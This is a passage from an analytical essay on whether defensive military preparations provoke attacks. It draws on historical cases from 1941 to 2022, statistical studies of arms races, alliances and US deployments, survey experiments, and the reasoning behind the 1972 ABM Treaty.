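The order did allow some preparation. Troops were to occupy the border fortifications secretly and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn. The headquarters in Belarus passed the order on to three armies in a telegram that appears in the Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)*, a Russian catalogue of wartime documents. Many units received it only after the bombing had begun, and those that received it in time had to prepare for an attack without responding to provocations.

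Stalin had other reasons for holding back. He thought Hitler would not willingly fight Britain and the Soviet Union at once, and he expected an ultimatum before any attack. The Red Army was in the middle of a large expansion and would have benefited from another year of peace. Earlier warnings had named several dates that passed without an attack. A companion catalogue, the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, lists a telegram sent from Sofia on 20 June that predicted an attack on the 21st or 22nd, but by then Stalin had learned to distrust such reports.

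Stalin did take some protective measures. In the spring of 1941, the Soviet Union called up about 800,000 reservists for what it described as training and began moving several armies west from the interior. He accepted preparations he could disguise but resisted those German troops would see at the border.

The surprise did great damage. *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history of the war, says that German troops had taken every bridge on the border rivers between the Baltic and the eastern Carpathians before Moscow issued its first order to counter-attack. They captured Soviet soldiers in their barracks. Soviet historians later estimated that the Soviet Union lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, roughly two-thirds of them on the ground.

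An alert a day earlier would probably have saved many of those aircraft and some of the bridges. The Soviet navy is a rough comparison. Its commander, Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, put the fleets on full readiness just before midnight on 21 June, and claimed in his memoirs that they lost no ships in the first raids. But the Germans attacked the fleets with far fewer aircraft, so readiness was not the only difference.

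Stalin's restraint is much harder to blame for the defeats of the next five months. The army had lost thousands of experienced officers in his purges, and many of its new tank units were short of radios, trucks and training. Moving more of it to the border might have made matters worse, because German tanks surrounded the forces furthest forward. In 1965 Zhukov himself wrote that the Soviet Union would have been beaten sooner if it had deployed all its forces on the border.

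Hitler had ordered his generals to prepare the invasion of the Soviet Union in December 1940, so a later Soviet alert could not have provoked him into deciding on it. At worst, an alert might have made him attack slightly earlier, and by 21 June 1941 even that was no longer a serious risk. Stalin's caution would have made sense if the German leadership had been frightened or divided, but he kept to it long after the evidence pointed to a settled plan.

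### Israel, 1973

Israel's leaders held back in several ways in 1973, and for different reasons. In the spring, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war, although the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought an attack unlikely. No attack came. The records of the discussions suggest that most of the measures were meant to strengthen the army over months or years, and that the reservists were called up for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Many accounts instead describe an expensive mobilisation that Israel was then reluctant to repeat.

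Egypt might never have intended to attack in May, or Israel's alert might have helped persuade it to wait. An alert that deters an attack looks like a false alarm afterwards. The episode strengthened Zeira's reputation, which gave his superiors a reason to trust him the next time.

#### The reserves

In early October 1973, Egypt and Syria massed troops on Israel's borders. Reservists made up three-quarters of Israel's military strength, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, said that calling them up would take at least 24 hours, according to minutes of a cabinet consultation reported by The Jerusalem Post. On 5 October Israel put its regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves.

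Faulty intelligence explains most of that decision. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed Military Intelligence for clinging to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Zeira had also promised enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the army had based its defence plans on that promise. The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

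Elazar resigned in protest at the findings. In a letter reported by the Jewish news agency JTA, he wrote that nobody at headquarters had suggested calling up the reserves. If he was right, nobody rejected a proposal to mobilise that week for fear of provoking Egypt, because no one had made one. Overconfidence also mattered. The Israeli analyst Shmuel Even concludes in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019) that Elazar and Dayan both underestimated the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold the line until the reserves arrived.

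Fear of provocation had some influence. A chapter listed under the name of Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, mentions a fear that total mobilisation would lead to escalation, alongside the belief that the Arab armies were only exercising. According to *'Wrong assessments'* in The Australian Jewish News, Zeira told the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 5 October that the enemy's readiness "stems mainly from fear of us". If that had been true, a large call-up would have increased the fear and could have made escalation more likely.

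That evening Meir's office sent a telegram asking the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to tell Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel did not intend to attack, but would respond with all its strength if they did (Israel State Archives, 2014). The message combined reassurance with a threat, much as Jervis recommended. It had little chance of working, because Egypt and Syria were about to attack to regain territory, which a promise not to attack them would not return.

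#### The morning of 6 October

Before dawn on 6 October an Egyptian source warned that the attack would come that day. At 8.05 Meir met her advisers to decide how many reservists to call up and whether to strike first.

Dayan wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 men and Elazar wanted 200,000. Dayan argued that if Israel called up everyone before a shot was fired, people would immediately say it was the aggressor. Elazar replied, according to the minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, that they would say so in any case, and that he preferred to take the blame and win. He added that a large call-up might affect the Arab governments by showing them they had lost the advantage of surprise. Meir sided with Elazar.

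A first strike was a different kind of decision because it would have been an attack, not just preparation for one. Elazar said that Israel's air force could destroy Syria's air force by noon and its missile batteries in another 30 hours. Dayan refused to strike "even five minutes" early. Meir was tempted but decided against it because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Tsoref's essay on Meir's leadership gives the same explanation. Kissinger had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started a war. Meir feared that Washington would blame her, which is different from fearing that a strike would make Egypt more willing to fight.

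#### The price of waiting

The attack began shortly before 2 p.m., about four hours earlier than Israel expected. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), the Center for Israel Education's collection of translated documents and commentary. Syrian troops nearly reached the edge of the Heights before reservists helped to stop them. Elazar later admitted, in another report by JTA, that the war would "undoubtedly have looked different" with a call-up 24 or 48 hours earlier. The Israel State Archives (2023) counts about 2,656 Israeli soldiers killed in the war. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier call-up would have saved, but the missing reservists would have helped most in the first two days, which were among the most dangerous of the war for Israel.

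It is less clear how much Israel lost by refusing the strike. Ynetnews' *2nd day* (2010) recounts that Meir regretted the decision by the next day. But Dayan said he did not know whether a strike would have changed the situation drastically. Egypt and Syria had strong anti-aircraft missiles, and a few hours of bombing might have achieved less than Elazar hoped. The refusal also gave Israel a stronger claim on American help. Its ambassador told Kissinger that the refusal had put the United States under a moral obligation, and a large American airlift of weapons began on 14 October. The United States also wanted to match Soviet deliveries to Egypt and Syria, so the airlift might have come anyway.

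Israel's experience is therefore strong evidence against leaving reserves at home while an enemy masses on the border, but much weaker evidence against avoiding provocation. A government that expected the attack but worried about American opinion could have called up its reserves on 4 October and still refused to shoot first.

### Ukraine in 2014 and 2022

On 27 February 2014 Russian special forces seized government buildings in Crimea. Ukraine's president had fled days earlier, and most members of the new government had been in office for less than a week. When Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council met on 28 February, the acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, proposed martial law, and every other member voted against it.

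Many of those at the meeting feared giving Russia an excuse to invade the rest of the country. Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) includes an abridged transcript in which the prime minister, Arseniy Yatseniuk, predicted that Russia would answer martial law by claiming to protect Russian speakers, as it had in Georgia in 2008. He compared imposing martial law to declaring war, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Crimea was occupied, Western countries cautioned Ukraine against “drastic steps”* (2016). Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in the governing coalition, said that President Putin was only waiting for Ukraine to give him a reason. During the meeting, the speaker of Russia's lower house telephoned Turchynov to pass on Putin's threat to treat Ukraine's leaders as war criminals if a single Russian died.

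But the members also thought Ukraine would lose. The acting defence minister, Ihor Teniukh, said Ukraine could gather about 5,000 combat-ready troops from the whole country. It had 15,000 in Crimea, of whom at most 2,000 would obey an order to fight, against more than 20,000 Russians. Another 38,000 Russian troops stood along the eastern border. If Ukraine sent its 5,000 to Crimea, Teniukh said, Russia would destroy them there, and Russian troops who crossed the northern border in the morning could be in Kyiv by evening. Tymoshenko said she would have supported active measures if Ukraine had one chance in a hundred of winning. Taken at her word, she objected mainly because she thought Ukraine could not win, and the danger of provoking Russia strengthened her objection.

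Western governments also advised restraint, according to the head of Ukraine's security service. He told the council that the Americans and the Germans were asking it to avoid active operations because they believed Putin would use them to launch a large land invasion. EUobserver (2016) took this to mean that EU powers and the United States had urged Ukraine not to resist. The transcript contains only second-hand reports of what Western officials said, so it is unclear from it how hard they pressed. Turchynov, who was the council's secretary when the transcript came out in 2016, appears bolder in it than his colleagues.

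The council still took some action. After losing the vote, Turchynov ordered officials to restore the army's ability to fight, mobilise and redeploy troops. These measures came too late for Crimea. The Verkhovna Rada (2014), Ukraine's parliament, reported that on 24 March he announced the council's decision to withdraw Ukraine's remaining units from the peninsula.

Critics argue that Ukraine had several weeks to act. Resistance at a few bases might have made the operation slower and bloodier for Russia, and Putin had taken care to make it look bloodless. Given Teniukh's numbers, resistance probably would not have saved Crimea. Restraint may have given Ukraine time to rebuild an army that could hardly fight in February. Russia did not invade the whole country that spring, but it backed an armed revolt in the eastern region of Donbas from April and sent regular troops there in August. Those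 events do not show whether Putin would have ordered a larger invasion if Ukrainian soldiers had opened fire in Crimea.

#### Before the full-scale invasion

Eight years later Ukraine had a much stronger army, and the United States had warned it repeatedly. Russia spent the winter of 2021–22 massing well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine's borders. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked foreign leaders and journalists not to spread panic. He began calling up reservists only on 22 February 2022, and ordered general mobilisation on the 24th, after the invasion had begun.

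Ukrainian commanders in Donbas restricted return fire and publicly denied Russian claims that Ukraine planned an offensive there, because they feared giving Russia a pretext. There is less evidence that this fear kept Ukraine from calling up its reserves. In an August 2022 interview with the *Washington Post*, Zelensky gave a largely economic reason for not warning the public openly. He said a warning would have driven people and money out of the country, and estimated that this would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. Many Ukrainian officials also doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion with the forces it had assembled.

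Ukraine made some preparations that Russia was less likely to notice, such as dispersing its aircraft and air-defence units. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and colleagues, 2022) credits this dispersal with helping them survive the first strikes. It also estimates that Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian troops north of Kyiv by about twelve to one, because Ukraine had expected the main attack in Donbas. Kyiv held, but Russian troops from Crimea reached the southern city of Kherson almost at once and controlled it by early March. An earlier call-up would have helped most in places like these, where Ukraine had few troops, but how much depends on whether commanders would have sent the extra men there or to Donbas.

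### Norway's limits on foreign bases

Norway held back for decades without being invaded. In January 1949, while Norway was considering whether to join NATO, the Soviet Union asked whether membership would mean foreign bases near the Soviet border. Norway replied on 1 February that it would not open bases to foreign forces unless it was attacked or threatened with attack. It joined NATO two months later and kept the policy. It later refused to store nuclear weapons in peacetime, and during the Cold War it kept most allied military activity away from the area closest to the Soviet Union.

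Norway announced the policy in direct reply to a Soviet question, which shows that it wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Johan Jørgen Holst, a scholar who later became Norway's defence minister, described the country's security policy as a balance between deterrence and reassurance. The policy also suited Norwegian politics, because many members of the governing Labour Party disliked the idea of foreign troops and the German occupation had ended only four years earlier.

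Norway held back by limiting its defensive measures and placing them further from the border, but it gave up much less than the other states in this section. It had its own army and a large reserve, and an attack on it could have meant war with the United States. To reduce the risk of waiting for help, Norway agreed in 1981 to let the United States store heavy equipment for a Marine brigade in central Norway, hundreds of miles from the Soviet border. In a crisis, the United States would then have to fly in little more than the troops. The historian Rolf Tamnes has shown that Norway also cooperated closely with the United States on airfields and intelligence-gathering throughout the period.

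Because Norway's promise was conditional, it also gave the country something to bargain with. In October 1961 the Soviet Union demanded military talks with neutral Finland, which many saw as a step towards stationing troops there. Norwegian ministers hinted that they might have to reconsider Norway's policy on bases. Khrushchev dropped the demand the following month. Finnish diplomacy and Khrushchev's other concerns may explain his retreat just as well, but the episode suggests how a state can use restraint to influence a rival if it can end that restraint.

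This doesn't prove that the policy kept Norway safe. Turkey, the only other NATO member that bordered the Soviet Union during the Cold War, accepted American bases and even nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union didn't attack it either. NATO membership may have protected both. The policy may still have kept relations calmer, since the missiles in Turkey became part of the Cuban crisis and nothing in Norway caused comparable trouble. But the policy didn't end Soviet complaints. In 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane bound for the Norwegian airfield at Bodø, Khrushchev threatened to strike bases that received such flights.

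### Why failed restraint is easier to find

Soviet troops occupied the Danish island of Bornholm in May 1945 and left in April 1946, after Denmark assured Moscow that only Danish forces would replace them. Danish restraint may have helped to end the occupation peacefully, but people arguing about whether to hold back rarely cite it alongside Poland or Israel. When restraint ends in invasion, governments set up inquiries, generals write memoirs and historians study the delay for decades, but there is little to investigate when nothing happens.

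If historians write more about the crises that ended in an attack than about those that ended peacefully, restraint can look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 100 governments hold back in a crisis and adversaries attack ten of them. Historians write about all ten, but about only five of the 90 that stayed at peace. Someone who reads every book will find an attack in ten of the fifteen cases, and may conclude that restraint fails two-thirds of the time, when it actually fails one time in ten.

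Knowing how often adversaries attacked states that held back would not show whether restraint was a mistake. A researcher would also need to know how often they attacked states that took protective steps in equally dangerous crises. An attack rate of 10% among states that held back would mean that restraint doubled the risk if the rate among the other states was 5%, but halved it if that rate was 20%. Comparable crises are hard to find because governments often hold back when they think an attack is unlikely. Those governments will then stay at peace more often than governments that mobilise, whether or not restraint helped.

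Betts's research has the same limitation, because he started with surprise attacks and looked back at how the victims had responded to warning. This is a good way to learn why warnings fail, and it shows that fear of provocation delays a response often enough for defence planners to expect it. But it cannot show what share of all warnings governments met with restraint, or how often that restraint did no harm.

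A better method would be to start with the warnings and trace what followed each one. Israel received at least three serious warnings in under a year. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a consultation at which Elazar called a combined Egyptian and Syrian attack "a low probability, but it is a possibility". No war followed that warning or the one in May 1973. A government that did not call up its reserves after any of the warnings would have been right the first two times, but would have faced the October attack with a quarter of its army.

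## What studies of many crises and survey experiments show

Reiter's list of wars leaves out the preparations that ended peacefully, so political scientists have looked for broader evidence. Some compare large numbers of disputes to see whether those that followed a military build-up or deployment turned violent more often than the rest. Others run survey experiments on how people respond to hostile acts.

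### Arms races and war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured how fast each side's military had been growing before 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two growth rates, so the result was high only if both sides had been expanding quickly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by such an arms race, and in 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that an arms race was at the very least a warning that a dispute might escalate, and might play a central part in escalation.

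Critics doubted that the true gap could be so wide. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, objected to both Wallace's index and his coding of cases. The index multiplied two states' growth rates, which does not reliably identify races between them. If each state expands by 10% a year, the product is 100. If one expands by 50% and the other by 3%, the product is 150, although only one of them is racing. Wallace had also divided the world wars into pairs of states, counting the fighting between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, for example, as a separate case. These pairs supplied most of his wars. But the Second World War was already years old by 1945, so the Soviet attack on Japan provides little evidence about whether arms races start wars.

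Diehl then did his own count of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, and the gap shrank so much that it could easily have been due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes, including Diehl's measure on a larger set. She found a positive link between arms races and escalation whichever she used, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

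| Study | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races were unrelated to war, a gap as wide as Sample's would occur only about three times in 10,000. Still, about three-quarters of the arms races in her count ended without war. In all three counts, disputes after an arms race ended in war at least as often as other disputes, which fits poorly with the view that preparing for war is the way to keep the peace.

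However, an arms race is a poor proxy for a protective measure. These studies count growth in spending on both sides, whether the money went to bomb shelters or an invasion fleet.

### Why the counts do not show what caused the wars

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link is spurious if a third factor produces both. The obvious candidate is danger, because states arm against rivals they expect to fight, and their expectations are often right.

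Suppose there are 200 disputes. Half are over land that both sides badly want, and these end in war 30% of the time. The other half are over minor matters and end in war 5% of the time. Arming makes no difference to either figure. But governments can tell which disputes are serious, so arms races come before 80 of the serious disputes and only 20 of the minor ones. Then

- after an arms race, there are 80 × 30% + 20 × 5% = 25 wars in 100 disputes
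- without one, there are 20 × 30% + 80 × 5% = 10 wars in 100 disputes.

Those invented figures look much like Sample's, although the arms races in the example have no effect. Similar figures could appear even if arms races prevented wars. If serious disputes ended in war 30% of the time with an arms race and 40% without one, there would be 25 wars per 100 disputes with an arms race and 12 per 100 without, and arms races would still look dangerous.

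Studies that start from disputes also leave out arms races that deterred a rival from starting a dispute. Douglas Gibler and colleagues addressed this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by identifying arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made disputes and war more likely. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the difference in danger, but the more dangerous rivals may still be the ones that arm.

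### American forces abroad

Stationing troops in a threatened ally's region is much closer to a protective measure than an arms race is. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) is a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sponsored by the US Army. The researchers collected data on where the United States had kept eight types of forces since the Second World War, including armoured units, light infantry, fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers. They examined whether states were less likely to start a conflict with a country if American forces were there or nearby.

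Each observation was a pair of states in a given year, with one of them as the possible attacker. Only 146 observations involved war, too few to study alone, so the researchers also included 1,280 observations of lesser uses of force and 630 of threats or displays of force. They tried to separate the effect of the troops from the danger that had brought them there by using the forces present in the previous year, leaving out troops already in combat, and adjusting for the balance of power, territorial disputes and alliances.

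Heavy ground forces, such as armoured and artillery units, were most clearly associated with fewer conflicts, especially when they were in the region but outside the threatened country. Stand-alone air-defence units were also associated with fewer conflicts. There was little or no evidence that air and naval forces deterred adversaries, and the evidence was generally weaker for more mobile forces. The researchers suggest that an adversary may see a force that can easily leave as a weaker commitment, but they acknowledge that the effects of mobile forces may just be harder to measure.

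Light ground forces inside the threatened country were associated with more disputes, including violent ones, but not with more wars. Troops who operate close to an adversary may invite probing and accidental friction without being strong enough to deter the adversary. This result depends heavily on Japan, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The good record of heavy forces is a problem for the argument that armies should be able to defend but not invade, since tanks and mobile artillery are among the weapons best suited to attack. When Iraq threatened Kuwait again in 1994, the United States rushed forces to the Gulf. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared the ground troops most, because it thought they could overthrow it and air strikes could not. A neighbour with no plans to attack would have had the same reason to fear them. Keeping heavy units well back from the border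 may reduce that fear. This would fit RAND's finding about forces in the wider region, but the study did not test this explanation.

Selection works differently here than with arms races. The United States tends to send troops where it expects trouble, which should make the troops look provocative. Heavy forces are still associated with fewer conflicts, so that bias cannot explain the result. But most of these forces were in Europe, where they came with a close alliance and the threat of nuclear retaliation. It is hard to know how much protection the forces themselves added, and Frederick and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the troops caused the peace.

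The data on lesser disputes can also count protective measures as displays of force. One of RAND's examples of such a display is the American deployment of air-defence batteries near the border between the two Koreas in 2004. If an adversary responds to American troops by moving up its own air defences, the data may therefore record a new dispute even though the adversary is no more willing to fight than before.

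Some critics think American bases do more harm than good. A 2017 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the bases often increase tension by frightening adversaries into building up their own forces, and that deterrence usually comes from other sources. RAND's results are evidence against the claim that bases generally make war more likely. But RAND did not study whether bases make adversaries more hostile in ways short of a military dispute, or embolden the allies they protect.

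#### Sending forces during a crisis

RAND also examined roughly two dozen crises in which the United States rushed forces to help a threatened state. Little more than a quarter of them escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all crises. None escalated after the United States sent ground forces, and only one did after it sent air forces. This is some of the best statistical evidence against the fear that reinforcing a border in a crisis will set off a war.

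The evidence that sending ground forces during a crisis prevents escalation is weaker than it looks. Ground forces take a long time to transport, and the United States generally sent them where it already had bases, so its adversaries probably had good reason to take it seriously before the reinforcements arrived. The delay may also distort the comparison between crises with and without ground reinforcements. If fighting breaks out within three days, troops who need two weeks to arrive cannot have prevented it, and the crisis may be counted as one that escalated without them.

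The deployments also did not measurably help the threatened states get what they wanted. They seem to have worked better for preserving the status quo than for winning concessions or reversing an adversary's gains.

### Defensive alliances

An ally's promise of help might discourage an attack even if no troops move. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds sorted alliances by what their members had promised, using cases from 1816 to 1944. States were less likely to become the target of a dispute if their allies had promised to defend them, and more likely to start one if their allies had promised to join their attacks or stay neutral. Studies that don't separate these promises could easily miss both effects.

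In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the first finding. They looked at what happened after states formed defensive alliances. For the period before the nuclear age, they found no sign that the alliances deterred disputes and some sign that they provoked them. Leeds and Jesse Johnson replied in 2017 that this was a poor test of deterrence and defended the earlier result.

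Comparing states before and after they sign a defence pact can mislead, and so can comparing allied states with unallied ones. States often sign a pact because a threat is growing, so disputes may become more common afterwards even if the pact prevents some of them. The first comparison would then make the pact look provocative. But governments may also avoid promising to defend a country that they expect to be attacked soon. Allied states would then be safer than unallied ones to begin with, and the second comparison would make the pact look more effective than it is. Whether defensive pacts deter or provoke remains unresolved, so a government has no good reason to assume that one will either reliably deter or usually provoke.

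### The first moves in a crisis

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied how states reacted to each other at the start of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They divided this early stage into the act that set off the crisis, the threatened state's response, and the first state's reply. They classed each move as violent or non-violent, then tested 18 predictions about when each kind of move would lead to a peaceful answer.

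The data supported five of the predictions. If a crisis began with a non-violent act, the threatened state was more likely to respond peacefully when the state that started the crisis spent heavily on its military or had many allies. The researchers think restraint by a strong state is unlikely to look like weakness. The other three successful predictions concerned the political difficulty of fighting. States that started crises were more likely to answer restraint with restraint if they had a good human-rights record. States on either side were more likely to do so if they had an ally with many other commitments, because that ally might not want to be drawn into a war.

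The predictions that failed matter more to the government deciding whether to call up its reserve. The researchers also expected restraint by a threatened state to work better if that state was militarily strong, but the data did not confirm this. The sample of 300 crises may just have been too small. Three moves that can each be violent or non-violent produce eight possible sequences, and dividing these further into strong and weak states leaves some groups with few cases.

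A bigger problem is that the study codes both military alerts and verbal admissions as non-violent responses. Libya, for example, put its whole military on alert in August 1981 after the US Sixth Fleet entered the Gulf of Sidra for manoeuvres. North Korea, in October 2002, admitted acquiring technology for nuclear weapons after an American official accused it of doing so. The study can therefore help a government decide whether to use violence, but it cannot show whether calling up the reserve is riskier than sending a diplomatic protest.

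Contrary to the researchers' prediction, states were more likely to meet violence with violence when the stakes were low. In 36 crises where neither side felt gravely threatened, many of them border clashes, all three opening moves were violent. The researchers suggest that states feel freer to shoot back when they don't expect a larger war, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and call the finding speculative.

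### Experiments on resolve

Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers randomly assign who learns about a hostile act. Dafoe and colleagues divided 1,761 Americans into five groups and gave them different versions of a dispute with China over US military access to the East and South China Seas. They asked how firmly the United States should stand, including whether it should use force, risk war, and accept economic losses and military deaths.

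Respondents became much more resolved after reading that a Chinese attack had killed an American pilot, but not after reading that a pilot had died in a weather accident on the mission. This difference helps rule out the explanation that people want to press on after any loss so that it will not have been for nothing, since the accident should then have raised resolve too. The researchers think the attack had a stronger effect because it threatened the country's honour and reputation.

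The experiment gives good evidence that some people become more willing to fight when an adversary harms them, but it did not test defensive preparations such as a call-up. The respondents were members of the public in one country who faced no real risk. Leaders who would have to fight the war might be more cautious.

Supporters of disarmament have drawn broader conclusions from this study than its results justify. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* says it shows that threatening or using harm "does not often work" in international politics. But an adversary can be angrier and still give way, and the experiment measured only what people wanted their government to do. Dafoe and colleagues themselves claim that harm often provokes, but leave open when it provokes and when it coerces. Another survey experiment, by Cho, measured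 anger and concern for honour as well as resolve, but it too tested the effect of a provocation rather than a defensive precaution.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States that bear more directly on defensive measures. They found signs that members of the public in both countries, like the leaders Jervis described, take their own side's good intentions for granted. The experiments cannot show how much this affects what governments do.

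A common remedy is to ask people to see the dispute from the adversary's point of view. Kertzer and colleagues found that this helps less than scholars had supposed and can backfire. A minister who imagines himself in a neighbouring state's position may realise that it is frightened. But if he already thinks the neighbour wants to seize a port, the exercise may only help him imagine how it would do so. Abbe (2026) also warns, in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, that trying to take the other side's perspective carries risks.

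### What the studies support together

Arms races go with more war and American troop deployments with less, but both results could be right because the situations differ. In an arms race, two rivals expand their forces together, and neither may end up any safer. An American division in an ally's region adds the strength of a much more powerful state to one side, and that state has usually made clear that it will fight. A government calling up its own reserve is in a different situation from both, so these results don't directly apply to it.

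In these studies, strong forces backed by a clear commitment have a better record than small or temporary ones, and keeping them back from the front line may help. The experiments suggest avoiding fatal incidents. A mutual build-up is a reason to watch a dispute more closely, whether or not the weapons themselves cause the danger.

A government cannot predict from these findings how its particular neighbour will react, because large opposing effects can cancel out in an average. In the earlier worked example, mobilising cut the chance of attack by a greedy neighbour from 20% to 5% and raised the chance of attack by a frightened one from 5% to 25%. If researchers studied equal numbers of each, they would find that mobilising raised the average chance of attack from 12.5% to 15%. They might reasonably report that it made little difference, although it changed the chance by at least 15 percentage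 points in every case. Frederick and colleagues recommend starting with the averages and then adjusting for what is known about the adversary. That makes sense, but the adjustment may have to be larger than any of the average effects.

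## Missile defence, from the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all their citizens undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Although an interceptor missile cannot seize territory or destroy a city, the agreement was made largely because a shield on one side seemed likely to prompt the other to build more weapons. It is the clearest case of rivals agreeing to give up a protective measure because of the reaction it would cause.

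### How a weak shield can threaten a rival

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack. The US defence secretary Robert McNamara called this "assured destruction" and described it as the essence of deterrence in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). Even a missile defence far too small to stop a full attack can weaken a rival's second strike.

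Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and the government builds 80 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the government struck first, it could destroy 90% of the rival's warheads before launch, and would then have two interceptors for each of the 40 that survived.

| Who strikes first | Warheads launched at the government | Stopped | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 400 | 40 | 360 |
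| The government | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The shield stops a tenth of a full attack but three-quarters of the retaliation. The ten warheads that get through would still be a catastrophe, and a sane government would probably not risk it. But the rival has to plan for a government that is desperate or believes war is about to start anyway.

To get 40 warheads through again, the rival needs 80 to survive a first strike. If the strike would still destroy 90% of its force, it has to build 400 more warheads. A full attack would then land 760 warheads on the government's territory, compared with 400 before the shield. The rival could instead put more of its missiles on submarines or trucks, so that 20% of them survived. That would restore its ability to retaliate without extra warheads, and the shield would still slightly reduce a full attack. The cheapest response would be to launch at the first sign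 of an incoming strike, which makes it more likely that a false alarm will start a war. Whether the shield leaves its owner worse off therefore depends on which response the rival chooses.

### The argument in Washington and the ABM Treaty

American officials debated this in December 1966, after the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (Office of the Historian, 1966) describes President Johnson hearing both sides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to protect 25 cities with the Nike-X system, which would cost $10 billion over ten years. They thought it might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war.

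McNamara said it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react to the shield. He estimated that if it did nothing to counter the shield and the United States struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die, compared with only 15 million Americans. No Soviet government could accept that, so it would add weapons until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand both its shield and its missile force. After two decades, each side would have spent $31–40 billion and be no safer.

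General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence. He argued that countermeasures would use up Soviet resources and that Soviet leaders, unsure whether their missiles would get through, would become more cautious. In a memorandum the following month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) wrote that Soviet missile-building did not depend on the American decision as directly as a State Department draft implied. They also thought announcing a deployment would press the Soviet Union to negotiate.

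American behaviour provided some of the best evidence for McNamara's view, because the officials responsible explained their motives, which historians usually have to infer. McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, told the meeting that the United States had gone ahead with Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry many warheads, and other weapons to make sure it could penetrate Soviet defences. McNamara thought those defences were almost worthless, and admitted that "we have over-reacted".

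McNamara made the argument public in September 1967. He said that if the United States built a heavy shield, the Soviet Union would be strongly motivated to offset it by adding offensive weapons. But in the same speech, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he announced a smaller system meant to defend against China. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was not yet persuaded that defences were the problem. The National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused" when McNamara lectured him on the subject that June.

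Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Its terms closely followed McNamara's reasoning, as the text and official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* show. Each country could defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national shield. Neither side could develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they would be little use for guiding interceptors inland.

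The choice of sites fits the invented example. Interceptors around a missile field help protect a country's ability to retaliate, which gives its rival no new reason to fear a first strike, whereas interceptors around every city would help the country escape the rival's retaliation. A 1974 protocol cut each side's allowance to one site.

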